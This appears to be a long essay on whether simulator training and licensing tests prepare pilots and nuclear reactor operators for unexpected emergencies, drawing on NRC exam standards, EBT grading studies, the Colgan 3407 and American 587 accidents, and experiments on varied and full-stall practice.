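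One set of results from such exercises is discouraging. *EATS Data* (2025), a trade-press article published by Halldale in November, reported a talk by Frank Steiner, managing director of conavitra, which sells concordance services. His team analysed 2,662 ratings of standard videos. When the airline's own standard gave the pilot a 1 or 2 in at least one competency, only 67.7 per cent of instructors gave a 1 or 2 in any competency, even counting those who marked the wrong one. When the standard contained no grade below 3, 28.2 per cent of instructors still found a training need.

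Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 pilots need extra training. At those rates, instructors would identify 34 of them and miss 16. They would also pick out 268 of the other 950, so only about one in nine of the pilots sent for extra training would need it. Steiner has a commercial interest in the problem, and an airline's instructors decided the "right" answer in each case. But the instructors tested had already had standardisation training, and the test was easy.

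### Whether the competencies carry over

Even if graders agreed perfectly, it would still be unclear whether a good grade predicts how a pilot will handle an event they have never practised. EASA believes that a pilot who masters a limited number of competencies should be able to manage situations that nobody in the industry foresaw. It calls the scenarios merely a vehicle for developing those competencies. EBT therefore depends heavily on what researchers call "transfer of training", the effect of training on performance in a different setting.

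ICAO defines a competency as a dimension of human performance used to "reliably predict successful performance on the job". This wording makes the link sound established, but a definition is not evidence that any of the nine competencies predicts performance. In support, EASA cites an EU-funded project on manual flying in modern airliners, but the passage it quotes only proposes that competency training could make crews more resilient and gives no test results.

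The accident data also don't show whether practising some events prepares pilots for others. They are good evidence that go-arounds and manual handling deserve more practice, but a pilot who gets better at go-arounds by practising them may or may not be better prepared for a water leak in the electronics.

The most striking figures come from Michael Varney, who led IATA's EBT project and now runs Salient, a consultancy that helps airlines introduce EBT. According to Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025), a report of another conference talk, one of Salient's clients cut its rate of failed checks from 3.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Another had 65 to 70 per cent fewer runway safety incidents within three years. More than 90 per cent of pilots surveyed said that EBT improved their confidence and competence.

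Failures fell immediately after the switch, and pilots are unlikely to have improved that quickly. EBT provides training during the module for many shortcomings that the old check might have recorded as failures, so the same pilots could well fail less often under the new rules. Varney reports that one customer worried about this: "We can't be doing this right; no one's failing anymore."

The runway figure is more persuasive because it comes from actual operations. But Varney says the airline had targeted the causes of those incidents, so the result mostly supports training aimed at a known problem. The article names neither airline and gives no comparison with airlines that kept their old training, where incidents may also have fallen.

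None of these figures is an accident rate, so they cannot show that EBT prevents accidents. Such evidence would be hard to collect because fatal accidents are rare. Generation 4 jets average about 0.1 per million flights, according to the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.232(b)(3) EBT programme assessment and training topics*. At that rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would have about one fatal accident every 20 years, too few to show whether its training made a difference. Pooling many airlines would give researchers more accidents to count, but the airlines that volunteer for EBT may already have had better training departments.

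Simulators offer a quicker test, because an experimenter can surprise pilots with an event they have not practised and compare those who had different training. EBT's evaluation phase already includes a little surprise. The CAA says that go-arounds in its scenarios should be unexpected, unlike the engine failure in a traditional check. But the CAA publishes its example scenarios, and pilots who return every six months have many chances to learn which events instructors like to use.

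## Simulator examinations for nuclear reactor operators

Reactor operators expect trouble in a simulator test, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tries to make sure they cannot guess what kind. Airline pilots, by contrast, know before a check that an engine will probably fail just after V1. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021), usually called NUREG-1021, requires every scenario in the licensing test to be new or substantially altered, and bars people who have seen the scenarios from training the applicants. Its twelfth revision took effect in March 2022.

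### Three tests for a licence

Reactor operators work the controls under the direction of senior reactor operators, who also decide what the plant's operating limits require when equipment breaks. Power companies train both, typically for about 18 months. Each licence covers only the reactor or reactors named on it, so it is narrower than a pilot's type rating.

The written examination has 75 multiple-choice questions for a reactor operator and 100 for a senior operator, with an overall pass mark of 80 per cent. It covers the plant's systems and procedures, as well as reactor theory, heat transfer and fluid mechanics.

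The next part is the walkthrough, a series of short tasks that applicants do alone. A reactor operator has 15, some in the simulator and some out in the plant, and must complete at least 12 satisfactorily. In four to six of the tasks, the usual method does not work and the applicant has to find the alternative in the procedures. Applicants do not operate real plant equipment during the test. If the task is to close a valve, they have to describe turning the handwheel clockwise and watching the stem move inward until they feel resistance, rather than just pointing at the valve and saying that it is closed.

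The simulator test normally consists of two or three scenarios, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Applicants work in a crew, with a supervisor, one operator at the reactor controls and another looking after the turbine and the rest of the plant. They switch positions between scenarios, and each applicant usually has a separate examiner. If there are too few applicants, qualified stand-ins complete the crew but may not coach the applicants. The company may write the test, but the NRC approves it and NRC examiners always run it.

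A licence lasts six years, and operators must keep requalifying while they hold it. Federal rules require a training programme that repeats at least every two years, with a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. Companies normally run the programme and its tests themselves, under NRC inspection. When the NRC conducts a requalification test, it normally uses five walkthrough tasks and two scenarios of about an hour each, and it judges the crew as well as its members. An operator who works too few shifts in a calendar quarter must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before resuming licensed duties.

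### A copy of one control room

Two reactors from the same designer can have different pumps, panels and procedures. US operators therefore train on a "plant-referenced" simulator, which reproduces the control room of a particular plant and lets the crew use that plant's procedures. Under section 55.46 of the federal rules, the simulator must respond as the plant would to the operators' actions, and to the normal, disturbed and accident conditions it was built to simulate. If trainees use it to get their required experience of changing the reactor's power, its models must match the plant's most recent load of fuel. The company that runs the plant must keep testing the simulator throughout its life and correct any discrepancies.

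The technical standard for these simulators, ANSI/ANS-3.5, first appeared in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. A later edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2009), calls for tests of the simulator in steady operation, during normal manoeuvres and during malfunctions, as well as tests of its reactor core model. Engineers also run training scenarios to see whether the simulator behaves properly, and after a real disturbance at the plant they can compare the simulator with what happened.

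For malfunctions, the standard has traditionally required that readings move in the right direction, that the results obey the laws of physics, and that the same alarms and automatic actions occur as in the plant. This is looser than the numerical limits for aircraft simulators, and it would be hard to tighten because engineers can't deliberately break a large coolant pipe in a working power station to collect data. For the worst accidents, they have to compare the simulator with other computer models and with expert judgement.

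Operators depend more on simulators as plants become more reliable. The American Nuclear Society notes that reactors now routinely run from one refuelling to the next without a shutdown, so operators get less experience in the plant. Younger operators learn much of what they know about plant problems from simulators.

If the simulator does something inexplicable during a test, or goes beyond the conditions it can model, the examiners stop the scenario. Otherwise applicants must act on what the instruments show, even if they suspect a fault in the simulator.

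### How examiners build a scenario

NUREG-1021 sets targets for each scenario:

| Ingredient | Target |
|---|---|
| Abnormal events, such as a failed instrument | 2–4 |
| Major transients, such as a loss of coolant | 1–2 |
| Further failures after the crew has entered the emergency procedures | 1–2 |
| Emergency procedures that need substantial action | 1–2 |
| Contingency procedures | At least 1 in the whole set of scenarios |
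| Critical tasks identified in advance | At least 2 |

A chief examiner can accept a scenario that misses most of these targets if there is a written explanation, but the scenario must include at least two critical tasks.

A scenario starts with the plant in a typical state, perhaps with a pump out for repair, and gets worse. A major transient follows, serious enough to trigger a protective system, such as the one that shuts down the reactor. After the crew turns to the emergency operating procedures, something else fails, and this failure has to influence the crew's strategy. For example, a high-pressure pump that won't start makes little difference after a large pipe break, because the pressure has already fallen, but in a small leak it may be the only pump that can get water in.

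Contingency procedures apply when a basic safety function is in serious danger or the plant has badly deteriorated. Examples include a loss of all alternating-current power and a reactor that keeps running when it should have shut down.

The early events in a simulator scenario should not always lead to the same accident. For example, a steam generator transfers heat from the reactor's water to a separate water supply through thousands of thin tubes. If a small tube leak always grew into a rupture, applicants would prepare for a rupture when they saw the leak, and the examiners would mostly learn that the applicants knew the pattern. Exam writers who take a scenario from a company's collection therefore have to vary the events that lead up to the main one.

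In other ways, the scenarios are tidier than real accidents. Scenario writers should not let one fault completely hide another, since the crew might miss the hidden fault and leave the examiners nothing to grade. They should avoid several unrelated pipe breaks and leave enough time between failures for the crew to analyse each one. Examiners may not secretly leave a switch in the wrong position, although at Three Mile Island somebody had left two emergency feedwater valves closed and the operators took eight minutes to notice. These restrictions make the test fairer and easier to mark, but they also make it a weaker test of how well a crew makes sense of conflicting alarms, a skill the Lion Air crew badly needed.

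### What makes a task critical

A critical task is an action that must be done correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. It might restore a safety function, carry out an essential step of the emergency procedures or prevent a new danger. If an applicant's mistake seriously endangers the plant, the examiners can add a critical task based on it after the scenario, even if the applicant later repairs the damage.

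The NRC requires four elements:

- **A cue.** An alarm, reading, message or procedure step indicates that the crew should act.
- **Feedback.** At least one crew member can see whether the action is working, or that conditions are deteriorating without it.
- **A success path.** The equipment still available in the scenario makes it possible to do the task.
- **A measurable standard.** Examiners can observe the action and have agreed in advance when it is too late.

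The fourth is the hardest to get right. If the standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump", an operator who starts it when the pressure reaches zero has met the standard. The author has to add a limit, preferably the point where a safety function is severely challenged or the crew must change strategy. An applicant's "understanding" cannot be the standard because nobody can observe it directly.

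Test authors do not always manage this. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) describes an audit of 14 operating tests. Two critical tasks had limits that applicants could not, or probably could not, have reached. In one, the crew had to act before completing a step of the procedure, but the scenario made it impossible to complete the step without acting, so nobody could fail. Three of the tests contained time limits with no evident basis, and in two cases the only recorded reason was "agreement by management". On two occasions, test authors had not marked a task as critical although it met the criteria. The staff recommended a new instruction that it must be possible to fail a critical task.

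### Four steam generators at Millstone

A scenario in the NRC's *Simulator Guide* for a re-examination at Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut combines these elements. Plant staff wrote it in December 2021, shortly before Revision 12 took effect, but it meets that revision's numerical targets. The applicant plays the supervisor. The reactor is at full power, and one of two pumps that remove leftover heat is out of service with an oil leak.

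1. **A sump pump loses power.** An alarm sounds, and a worker reports a tripped breaker. The alarm procedure lists four operating limits to consider, none of which applies. The supervisor has to remember that the pump is also part of the equipment for detecting reactor leaks, and that a different limit covers it.

2. **A pressure sensor reads too high.** The control system responds to the false reading by spraying water into the pressurizer, which lowers the true pressure. An operator takes manual control and closes the spray valves, and the supervisor has the crew switch to a working sensor.

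3. **The condenser loses vacuum.** The condenser turns steam from the turbine back into water. The crew looks for the cause, but the scenario doesn't contain one to find. Once the examiner has seen enough of the search, the simulator operator makes the vacuum worse, and the crew has to reduce power quickly.

4. **The turbine shuts down but the reactor does not.** The automatic shutdown fails, and so does the first manual switch. A second switch, on another panel, works.

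5. **All four steam generators lose pressure.** With the turbine closed and the reactor still running for a moment, pressure rises and relief valves open. One safety valve on each steam generator then fails to close. Steam pours out of all four, and the reactor's water cools too fast.

6. **A relief valve on the pressurizer sticks open.** Water escapes from the reactor system, as it did at Three Mile Island. The crew has to close a second valve, the block valve, to stop it. This is the first critical task.

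7. **A drain valve on one steam generator sticks.** The supervisor sends a worker to close another valve by hand.

The crew starts with the general procedure for a reactor shutdown, then moves to one for a faulty steam generator. That procedure assumes that at least one of the four steam generators is intact. None is, so the crew has to move to a contingency procedure. Its second step contains the other critical task, cutting the water supply to each steam generator to 100 gallons a minute. A higher flow would cool the reactor unnecessarily fast and strain its cooling system, but a much lower flow could let the steam generators dry out.

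Both critical tasks are written steps in the procedures. The crew has to notice the open valves, keep its place in the procedures and reach the right document, but it doesn't have to invent a response. This is largely deliberate, because emergency procedures of this kind are designed to let crews respond to symptoms before anyone knows what has broken. A pass is good evidence that the supervisor can use the procedures under pressure, but weaker evidence that the supervisor could handle an accident the procedures don't fit.

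The limits are also generous. The crew must close the block valve by the end of step 12, which instructs them to check for it. A crew could fail by overlooking the open valve and moving on. But the task has no limit in minutes, so a slow crew could lose a lot of water and still pass.

### How examiners mark the test

Examiners grade a reactor operator on four competencies: diagnosing conditions, using procedures, operating controls and communicating. They also grade senior operators on directing the crew and applying the plant's operating limits. Each competency has three or four parts, and each part starts with 3 points.

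The NRC normally deducts 1 point for an ordinary mistake. It deducts 2 for a "significant" one, such as causing an avoidable reactor shutdown or unexpectedly changing the power by more than 10 per cent, and all 3 for failing a critical task. For communication, it deducts nothing for the first mistake in each part.

Suppose a reactor operator misreads the state of the plant and so fails a critical task. If the examiner puts this down to diagnosis alone, and the applicant has full marks for the other two parts of that competency, the weighted grade is:

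(0.33 × 3) + (0.34 × 0) + (0.33 × 3) = 1.98

The grade must normally be above 1.8, so the applicant can still pass. One ordinary mistake in either of the other parts would reduce the grade to 1.65, which is a fail.

An applicant can fail a task described as essential to public safety and still get a licence. Revision 12 tightened this rule somewhat. According to the NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes* (2021), a second critical failure now fails the applicant automatically. An examiner can also recommend failing someone for a single mistake with serious safety consequences, regardless of the score, but headquarters must agree in writing with the regional office.

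If an applicant reaches for the wrong switch and a crewmate intervenes, the examiners mark the applicant on what would have happened without the intervention. This prevents a strong crew from masking a weak applicant's mistakes. But real crews rely on catching each other's mistakes, so an individual's marks may be a poor guide to how safely the whole crew would run the plant.

### Keeping the scenarios secret

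Anyone at the company who learns the details of a test has to sign a security agreement. From then until the test is over, they may not teach the applicants in class, coach them in the simulator, supervise their practice on shift or hint at which of several question banks to study. Companies have complained that they need extra instructors as a result, but the NRC's *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025) says that a general relaxation of these restrictions is unlikely.

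According to the same document, test papers are safe in a locked room with removable ceiling tiles while the exam writer takes a toilet break, but over a weekend it may be wiser to lock them in a cabinet. Staff also have to check the simulator for stored snapshots of earlier sessions and for screens elsewhere in the building that may display a scenario, since either can reveal exam content.

Examiners may run the same scenario for several crews on one day if they keep the crews apart, but they may not use it again the next day. The NRC does not accept signed promises of confidentiality as a substitute for these rules. To prevent leaks, it also bars companies from making video or audio recordings of the test. The simulator's data and the examiners' notes remain, but a second examiner cannot watch the performance later and grade it independently, the way airline instructors grade standard videos.

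A scenario modified from an old one must include at least two events that did not appear in the plant's previous two licensing tests, unless the operators now have to respond differently. Exam writers must also change a scenario from the company's own collection enough that applicants will not immediately recognise it. The rules for the walkthrough are much less strict. Up to 9 of a reactor operator's 11 tasks on plant systems may come unchanged from the company's collection, and up to 3 may come from the last two tests.

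The simulator scenarios are thus held out from training, unlike the pilots' engine failure. But the new element is mostly the combination of failures. Applicants have studied the procedures for all these emergencies and may have practised many of the individual failures, so the test shows how well they handle familiar faults in an order they have not practised.

### Pass rates

Very few applicants fail. The NRC reviewed 82 examinations held between April 2022 and June 2024 and compared them with results under the previous edition:

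| | Revision 11 | Revision 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed overall | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Passed the written examination | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Passed the operating test (walkthrough and simulator) | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Examiners recorded 11 critical and 27 significant deficiencies in the 75 operating tests from the first two years. Each test had about 12 applicants, so there was roughly one critical deficiency for every 80 applicants.

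The operating test now screens out only about 3 applicants in 1,000, so most of the selection must happen before it. This doesn't prove that the test is too easy. Companies give applicants their own screening examination near the end of the course, and have little reason to put forward someone who is likely to fail. The prospect of the NRC's test may also improve the training.

The high pass rate also makes it hard to tell whether the test predicts performance at work. Researchers would ideally compare people who passed with people who failed, but hardly anyone fails, and those who do are not allowed to run a reactor. The review checked whether pass rates had changed since Revision 11. Stable rates suggest that the new edition is about as demanding as the old one, but they are not evidence that either edition identifies people who will perform well at work.

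Inspection records give limited evidence about actual operations. In 2023, inspectors made 466 findings at US reactors and linked only 6 of them to training. The NRC also identified one relevant event, in December 2022, when licensed operators starting up a reactor withdrew the control rods too far and exceeded the plant's limit on how fast its power could rise. These numbers are somewhat reassuring, but few of the findings came from the kind of emergency that the simulator test covers.

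### Where trained crews go wrong

Simulator training produces far more data than licensing tests, and two projects use this data to estimate how often operators make mistakes. The NRC developed a database called SACADA with the South Texas Project power station. Instructors describe in advance what makes each task difficult, such as unclear readings or too little time, and after the session they and the crew record how well it went. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, divides simulator sessions into small actions, such as reading a gauge or operating a switch, and counts the errors.

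The basic error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. If operators skipped 4 of 2,000 procedure steps, the rate would be 0.2 per cent. Engineers use such rates to estimate the risk of an accident at a plant. The rates work best for routine actions that crews repeat many times. A wrong diagnosis is harder to represent this way, because a crew that has misunderstood the problem may carry out every later step of the wrong procedure correctly.

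An international study at the Halden research simulator in Norway found that crews' performance depended heavily on the situation. The NRC published the main results for ruptured steam generator tubes in 2011. Fourteen licensed crews each faced two versions of this accident and had to find and isolate the damaged steam generator. In the simple version, they took about 10 to 21 minutes, and only one crew missed the 20-minute limit. In the other, a broken steam pipe made the rupture harder to diagnose, and the usual radiation readings were missing. The crews took 20 to 45 minutes, and seven missed the 25-minute limit.

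Later in the harder version, a relief valve on the pressurizer stayed partly open, and the crews had five minutes to order its block valve closed. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open did so in time, while all seven whose indicator showed it as closed failed.

The groups were small, but a difference of seven to nothing is unlikely to be chance. All the crews were licensed and had to take the same action. That action was also the first critical task at Millstone, where the scenario included no false valve indication. Passing there showed that a supervisor could deal with a stuck valve when the instruments revealed it, as every crew at Halden could.

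## Pilots facing stalls they did not expect

Airline crews have good reason to expect trouble in a simulator but little reason to expect it on an ordinary flight. Aerodynamic stalls are a good test of how much this matters. Every airline pilot has practised responding to a stall warning, and the right first move is simple, yet several trained crews have died after doing the opposite.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Raising the nose increases lift up to a critical angle, beyond which the air no longer flows smoothly over the wing, so lift falls, drag rises and the aeroplane becomes harder to keep level. Most stalls begin with a loss of speed. At a fixed angle, lift varies with the square of the speed, so slowing from 180 knots to 131 removes about 47 per cent of the lift. To hold altitude, the pilot then has to make up the difference, usually by raising the nose.

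To recover, the pilot pushes the control column forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle of attack. The aircraft loses height as a result, because the engines may not have enough thrust to overcome the drag of a stalled wing. Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the column before the wing stalls. Some also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward once the angle becomes dangerous.

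### The old stall exercise

For decades, airlines taught pilots to respond to a stall warning but not to recover from an actual stall. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010) describes the exercise at Colgan Air, a regional airline. At 180 knots and at least 5,000 feet above the ground, the pilot cut the power to idle and held height and heading while the speed fell. When the warning came, the pilot called "stall", advanced the power levers to full rated power and called "check power". The two pilots then raised the landing gear and flaps in a set order.

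Pilots flew the stall exercise with the aeroplane set up for cruise, for take-off and for landing, and they knew beforehand which version they would fly. Instructors told them to stay within 100 feet of the starting height. Some of Colgan's examiners failed anyone who strayed further, while others treated the figure as a guide.

Since the wing never stalled in these exercises, pilots could recover mostly by adding power and hardly had to lower the nose. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, told a seminar that the exercises were "flown as a precision maneuver to get ready for a check ride", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010). Height is easy to measure, so it is a convenient standard for a check. But a pilot who has spent years trying not to lose 100 feet is poorly prepared for an emergency in which recovery requires losing height.

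### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On the night of 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. Ice can make a wing stall at a higher speed, so the Q400 has a switch that triggers the stall warning at a higher speed too. The switch was on, but the crew had chosen a landing speed of 118 knots, which was right for a wing without ice and 20 knots too low for that switch setting. The captain reduced power to slow down, and neither pilot reacted as the speed fell towards the warning speed.

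At 131 knots the stick shaker activated and the autopilot disconnected. The wing had not stalled, and the aeroplane still had enough speed for a straightforward recovery. Within a second the captain pulled the column back. He added power, but not full power. The nose rose, the wing stalled, and the aeroplane rolled 45 degrees to the left and then 105 degrees to the right. The stick pusher activated three times, and he pulled against it each time. The first officer raised the flaps without being told to, which reduced the lift further. About 27 seconds after the first warning, the aeroplane hit a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

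Both pilots had practised the stall exercise several times at Colgan, and the airline had recorded no problems. The exercise differed from the flight in most of the ways that mattered:

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 3407 |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | Announced in advance | Unexpected |
| Before the warning | Pilot flying by hand | Autopilot flying |
| Icing switch | Off | On, so the warning came early |
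| Stick pusher | Not in the syllabus | Activated three times |
| Wing | Never stalled | Stalled after the captain pulled |

One Colgan examiner had been demonstrating the stick pusher on his own initiative. He told investigators that about 75 per cent of the pilots who saw it in the simulator tried to override it.

The NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause, and its four contributing factors did not include stall training. It found that his inputs were "inconsistent with his training" and instead suggested startle and confusion. But it also found that the training had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall. In slides on the accident, the NTSB noted that Colgan's training followed standard industry practice, so any fault in the training extended well beyond one airline.

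The case against blaming the training is fairly strong. The aeroplane would have recovered if the captain had done what he had practised. Soon after the accident, another Colgan crew approaching Burlington, Vermont, forgot the same switch and got the same unexpected warning. That captain pushed forward, applied full power and landed normally. The captain of Flight 3407 had a weaker record. He had failed three tests for licences and ratings, and a check when he first tried to become a captain at Colgan. In a separate statement, the board's vice-chairman, Christopher Hart, complained that licensing does not distinguish between a pilot who passes at the first attempt and one who needs several. The chairman, Deborah Hersman, argued that the board should have listed fatigue as a contributing factor. The captain had slept in the crew room the night before and had been awake for at least 15 hours.

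But the Burlington captain was already flying by hand, so she did not have to take over from the autopilot while the stall warning sounded. The NTSB also cited crews in 1996 and 2004 who, like the Buffalo captain, had pulled back or failed to push forward during a stall. Flying's *The Mystery of Colgan 3407* suggests that training that played down recovery from full stalls may have contributed to such errors. Explanations based on individual weakness and poor preparation can both be true, because an exercise that every pilot can anticipate is unlikely to expose those who could not handle an unexpected stall.

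### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

One accident can't show how common the problem is. In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and gave them emergencies from their regular training, presented in the usual way. All 18 responded correctly every time. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in circumstances unlike those used in training, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

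Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills do not require pilots to recognize a stall. A pilot who knows that a stall is coming only has to carry out the recovery, but on a real flight the crew must first work out that the plane is stalling. The experiment changed both the pilots' expectations and the circumstances of the emergency, so it does not separate the effect of surprise from that of unfamiliar cues, though the two usually occur together in accidents.

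The FAA produced more detailed figures for stalls while comparing simulator software. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues briefed 45 airline pilots on a new recovery procedure whose first step is to lower the nose. The pilots then flew what they believed was a familiarisation approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington. At 2,100 feet the experimenters added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds. No crew would meet such a tailwind in normal weather, but it reliably stalled the aeroplane.

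All 45 pilots recovered, some barely. Only 10 followed the whole procedure, and only 19 held the nose-down input until the warning stopped. One pilot said "get the nose down, get the nose down" but failed to do it, and afterwards could not explain why. He rolled to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet.

The same pilots then practised stall recoveries and took an announced check, in which the average pilot met the higher of the two standards. Some of that improvement must have come from the practice, because the pilots had only heard the procedure described before the surprise stall. The experiment therefore doesn't show how they would have handled a surprise after training. It does show that someone can know the right response, and even say it aloud, without being able to carry it out.

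The pilots in the 747 study had learned a real skill, but part of what they had learned applied only to the test. Machine-learning researchers would recognise this as overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on slightly different ones. Language models trained on scenarios that resemble their tests can show something similar.

### Practice that varies

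If predictable practice is the problem, less predictable practice should help. Annemarie Landman, who studies pilot training in the Netherlands, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios may be "brittle", but that it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprise. She was about to publish an experiment on this question that she and her colleagues had run with 20 airline pilots.

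The simulator simulated a small twin-engine propeller aeroplane, a type few of the pilots flew regularly. When one engine fails in such an aeroplane, the other turns it to one side and tends to roll it. The pilot uses the controls to resist, but the controls become less effective as the speed falls. Below about 80 knots, they can't counteract full power on the good engine, so adding power, the natural response to flying too slowly, can roll the aeroplane over.

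Both groups of ten flew 14 practice runs with engine or rudder failures, which took about half an hour. In the predictable group, the instructor announced each failure and the pilots repeated it several times before moving on. The other group heard only that something would go wrong. For this group, the type of failure changed every two runs, and the side, timing and wind also varied. After the first run of each pair, the instructor explained the fault and how to handle it.

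The main test combined the failures in a way the pilots had not practised. The right engine lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to fly a circuit and land.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle setting on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
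| Average time to identify a false airspeed reading, in a separate test | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The throttle settings suggest a reason for the large difference in landings. Pilots who had experienced the failures in several forms seem to have understood that too much power at low speed was dangerous. They did not identify the engine failure any faster than the others. Three of them had lost roll control during practice, which might have taught them this danger directly, but the difference in landings remained statistically significant with those three excluded.

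The last row of the table is less encouraging. It shows a test in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, a fault unrelated to anything the pilots had practised. The varied group identified it slightly faster, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With so few pilots, the test could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result fits the idea that variation taught the pilots more about uneven thrust, and gives little evidence that it made them better at handling surprises in general. Evidence-based training needs something closer to that general improvement, since its competencies are meant to carry over to events that nobody foresaw.

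The test also came soon after the practice, so it can't show whether the advantage would last the six months until an airline pilot's next simulator session.

### Training that does harm

Training can also make people less safe by unintentionally giving them false information or bad habits, which is called "negative training". Colgan's pilots had watched a NASA video about ice on the tail, which can stall the tailplane instead of the wing. The recovery is to pull back and raise the flaps, the reverse of what a stalled wing needs. The manufacturer's tests had found that the Q400 was not prone to tailplane stalls, but some Colgan pilots thought it might be. The captain of Flight 3407 pulled back and his first officer raised the flaps. The NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was deliberately treating the problem as a tailplane stall, because the symptoms did not match and he never mentioned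 one, but it still concluded that the video could mislead pilots.

Simulators can convincingly mislead pilots about stalls. Engineers traditionally checked them against flight data only until soon after the stall warning. *Not Worth Being Upset* (Rosenkrans, 2011) reports that an international committee on training for extreme flight conditions found instructors using simulators beyond that point surprisingly often. The simulators were so accurate in ordinary flight that instructors trusted them there too. Bryan Burks, an airline captain on the committee, warned that very aggressive control inputs sometimes got pilots out of trouble sooner in the simulator, although the same inputs would have damaged the real aeroplane. Some simulators also briefly ignored the pilot's controls while the instructor set up the manoeuvre.

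American Airlines Flight 587 is the best-known example of the danger. On 12 November 2001, an Airbus A300 left New York's Kennedy Airport behind a Boeing 747 and flew through its wake. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other several times. The aeroplane swung from side to side until the forces on the tail fin exceeded what the fin was built to withstand, and it broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

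American Airlines had taught its pilots to recover from upsets, meaning unintended extreme attitudes or speeds. In one simulator exercise, an instructor told the pilot that the aeroplane was following a 747, and the simulator then rolled steeply. The software temporarily reduced the effect of the pilot's controls to make sure the roll happened. The exercise could lead a pilot to believe that a wake can roll a large airliner onto its side and that only very large rudder inputs will stop it. The simulator also could not show the aeroplane breaking. Years before the accident, a captain had questioned the first officer's aggressive use of the rudder in another wake, and the first officer had replied that the airline had trained him to do it.

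In 2004 the NTSB concluded that the first officer's rudder inputs had been unnecessary and excessive. It listed both American Airlines' training programme and the A300's sensitive rudder controls as contributing factors. The airline put more weight on the rudder design, while Airbus put more on the training. The accident doesn't show how much each mattered, but the simulator exercise clearly gave pilots a false picture of the aeroplane.

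### How accurate a simulated stall has to be

After the Colgan Air crash, regulators wanted pilots to practise full stalls in simulators, but this was where the simulators' software was weakest. Even a Level D simulator, the highest grade, could reproduce a full stall inaccurately. Manufacturers had flight-test data on full stalls for some airliners and little for others.

Schroeder and colleagues compared several versions of the simulator software for a Boeing 737. One was the original. Boeing built another from data on hundreds of real stalls, and the researchers treated it as the correct version. Engineers built a third without flight-test data, using wind-tunnel results, calculations and the opinion of a pilot who had stalled the aeroplane many times.

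Nine test pilots disagreed about which version of the simulation was best. Some thought the third version rolled too sharply, while others had seen the real aeroplane roll that way. Most complained that the shaking during a stall was still too weak, even after the researchers had more than doubled it.

The 45 airline pilots trained in three groups, one for each of these versions, and all took their announced check on Boeing's new version. Instructors' ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The original software seemed to do less harm than the researchers had feared, at least for an average pilot with a competent instructor. In the surprise stall, however, pilots using the original version rolled less and tended to lose less height, so a clumsy recovery could have looked better than it would have in the aeroplane.

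Airbus ran a more direct test in a real aircraft. Claude Lelaie, a former Airbus test pilot, told the Flight Safety Foundation seminar about four instructor pilots who had never experienced a stall in airline flying. They spent half an hour in a classroom and three hours in an A320 simulator, where they all recovered from stalls successfully. They then stalled a real A320. One of them entered a second stall while recovering, and in a high-altitude test some did not recognise the shaking that can precede a stall. Some of what they needed had not carried over from the simulator, even though they knew the stall was coming.

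Some instructors also feared that full-stall practice would teach pilots to respond late to warnings, because to reach the stall they have to fly past warnings that they are supposed to obey at once. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this at the Dutch research institute TNO with two groups of 20 airline pilots (*Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*). One group slowed the aeroplane themselves and waited for a set point, sometimes well past the first warnings, before recovering. The other began each exercise with the simulator paused at that point and recovered as soon as it restarted. Both groups then met an unexpected stall during a climb.

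Pilots who had practised flying past the warnings did not show the feared delay. They took an average of 2.36 seconds to start lowering the nose, against 2.49 seconds for the others. A rough calculation from the reported margins of error puts the true effect somewhere between half a second faster and a fifth of a second slower, so a large delay is unlikely. The groups also did not differ significantly in stress or in how much they adjusted the controls.

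The two groups may also have differed on other measures. The pilots who had flown into the stalls themselves tended to lower the nose more gently, which could mean better control or hesitation. They reported more time pressure in the surprise stall than in a test before training, while the other group's rating barely changed. When asked to tell stalls from other situations, none of them mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, but four pilots in the other group did. With so many measures, some differences of this size would be likely by chance, and the researchers call the study exploratory. *Negative transfer of training*, a fuller report on the experiment, found that the pilots as a whole improved on nearly every measure. The TNO researchers recommend using both methods.

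### The new rules and what remains predictable

Airbus, Boeing and three other manufacturers agreed on a common recovery procedure after the Colgan accident. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, lowers the nose until the warning stops, levels the wings, and only then adjusts the power as needed. Examiners no longer fail a pilot just for losing 100 feet.

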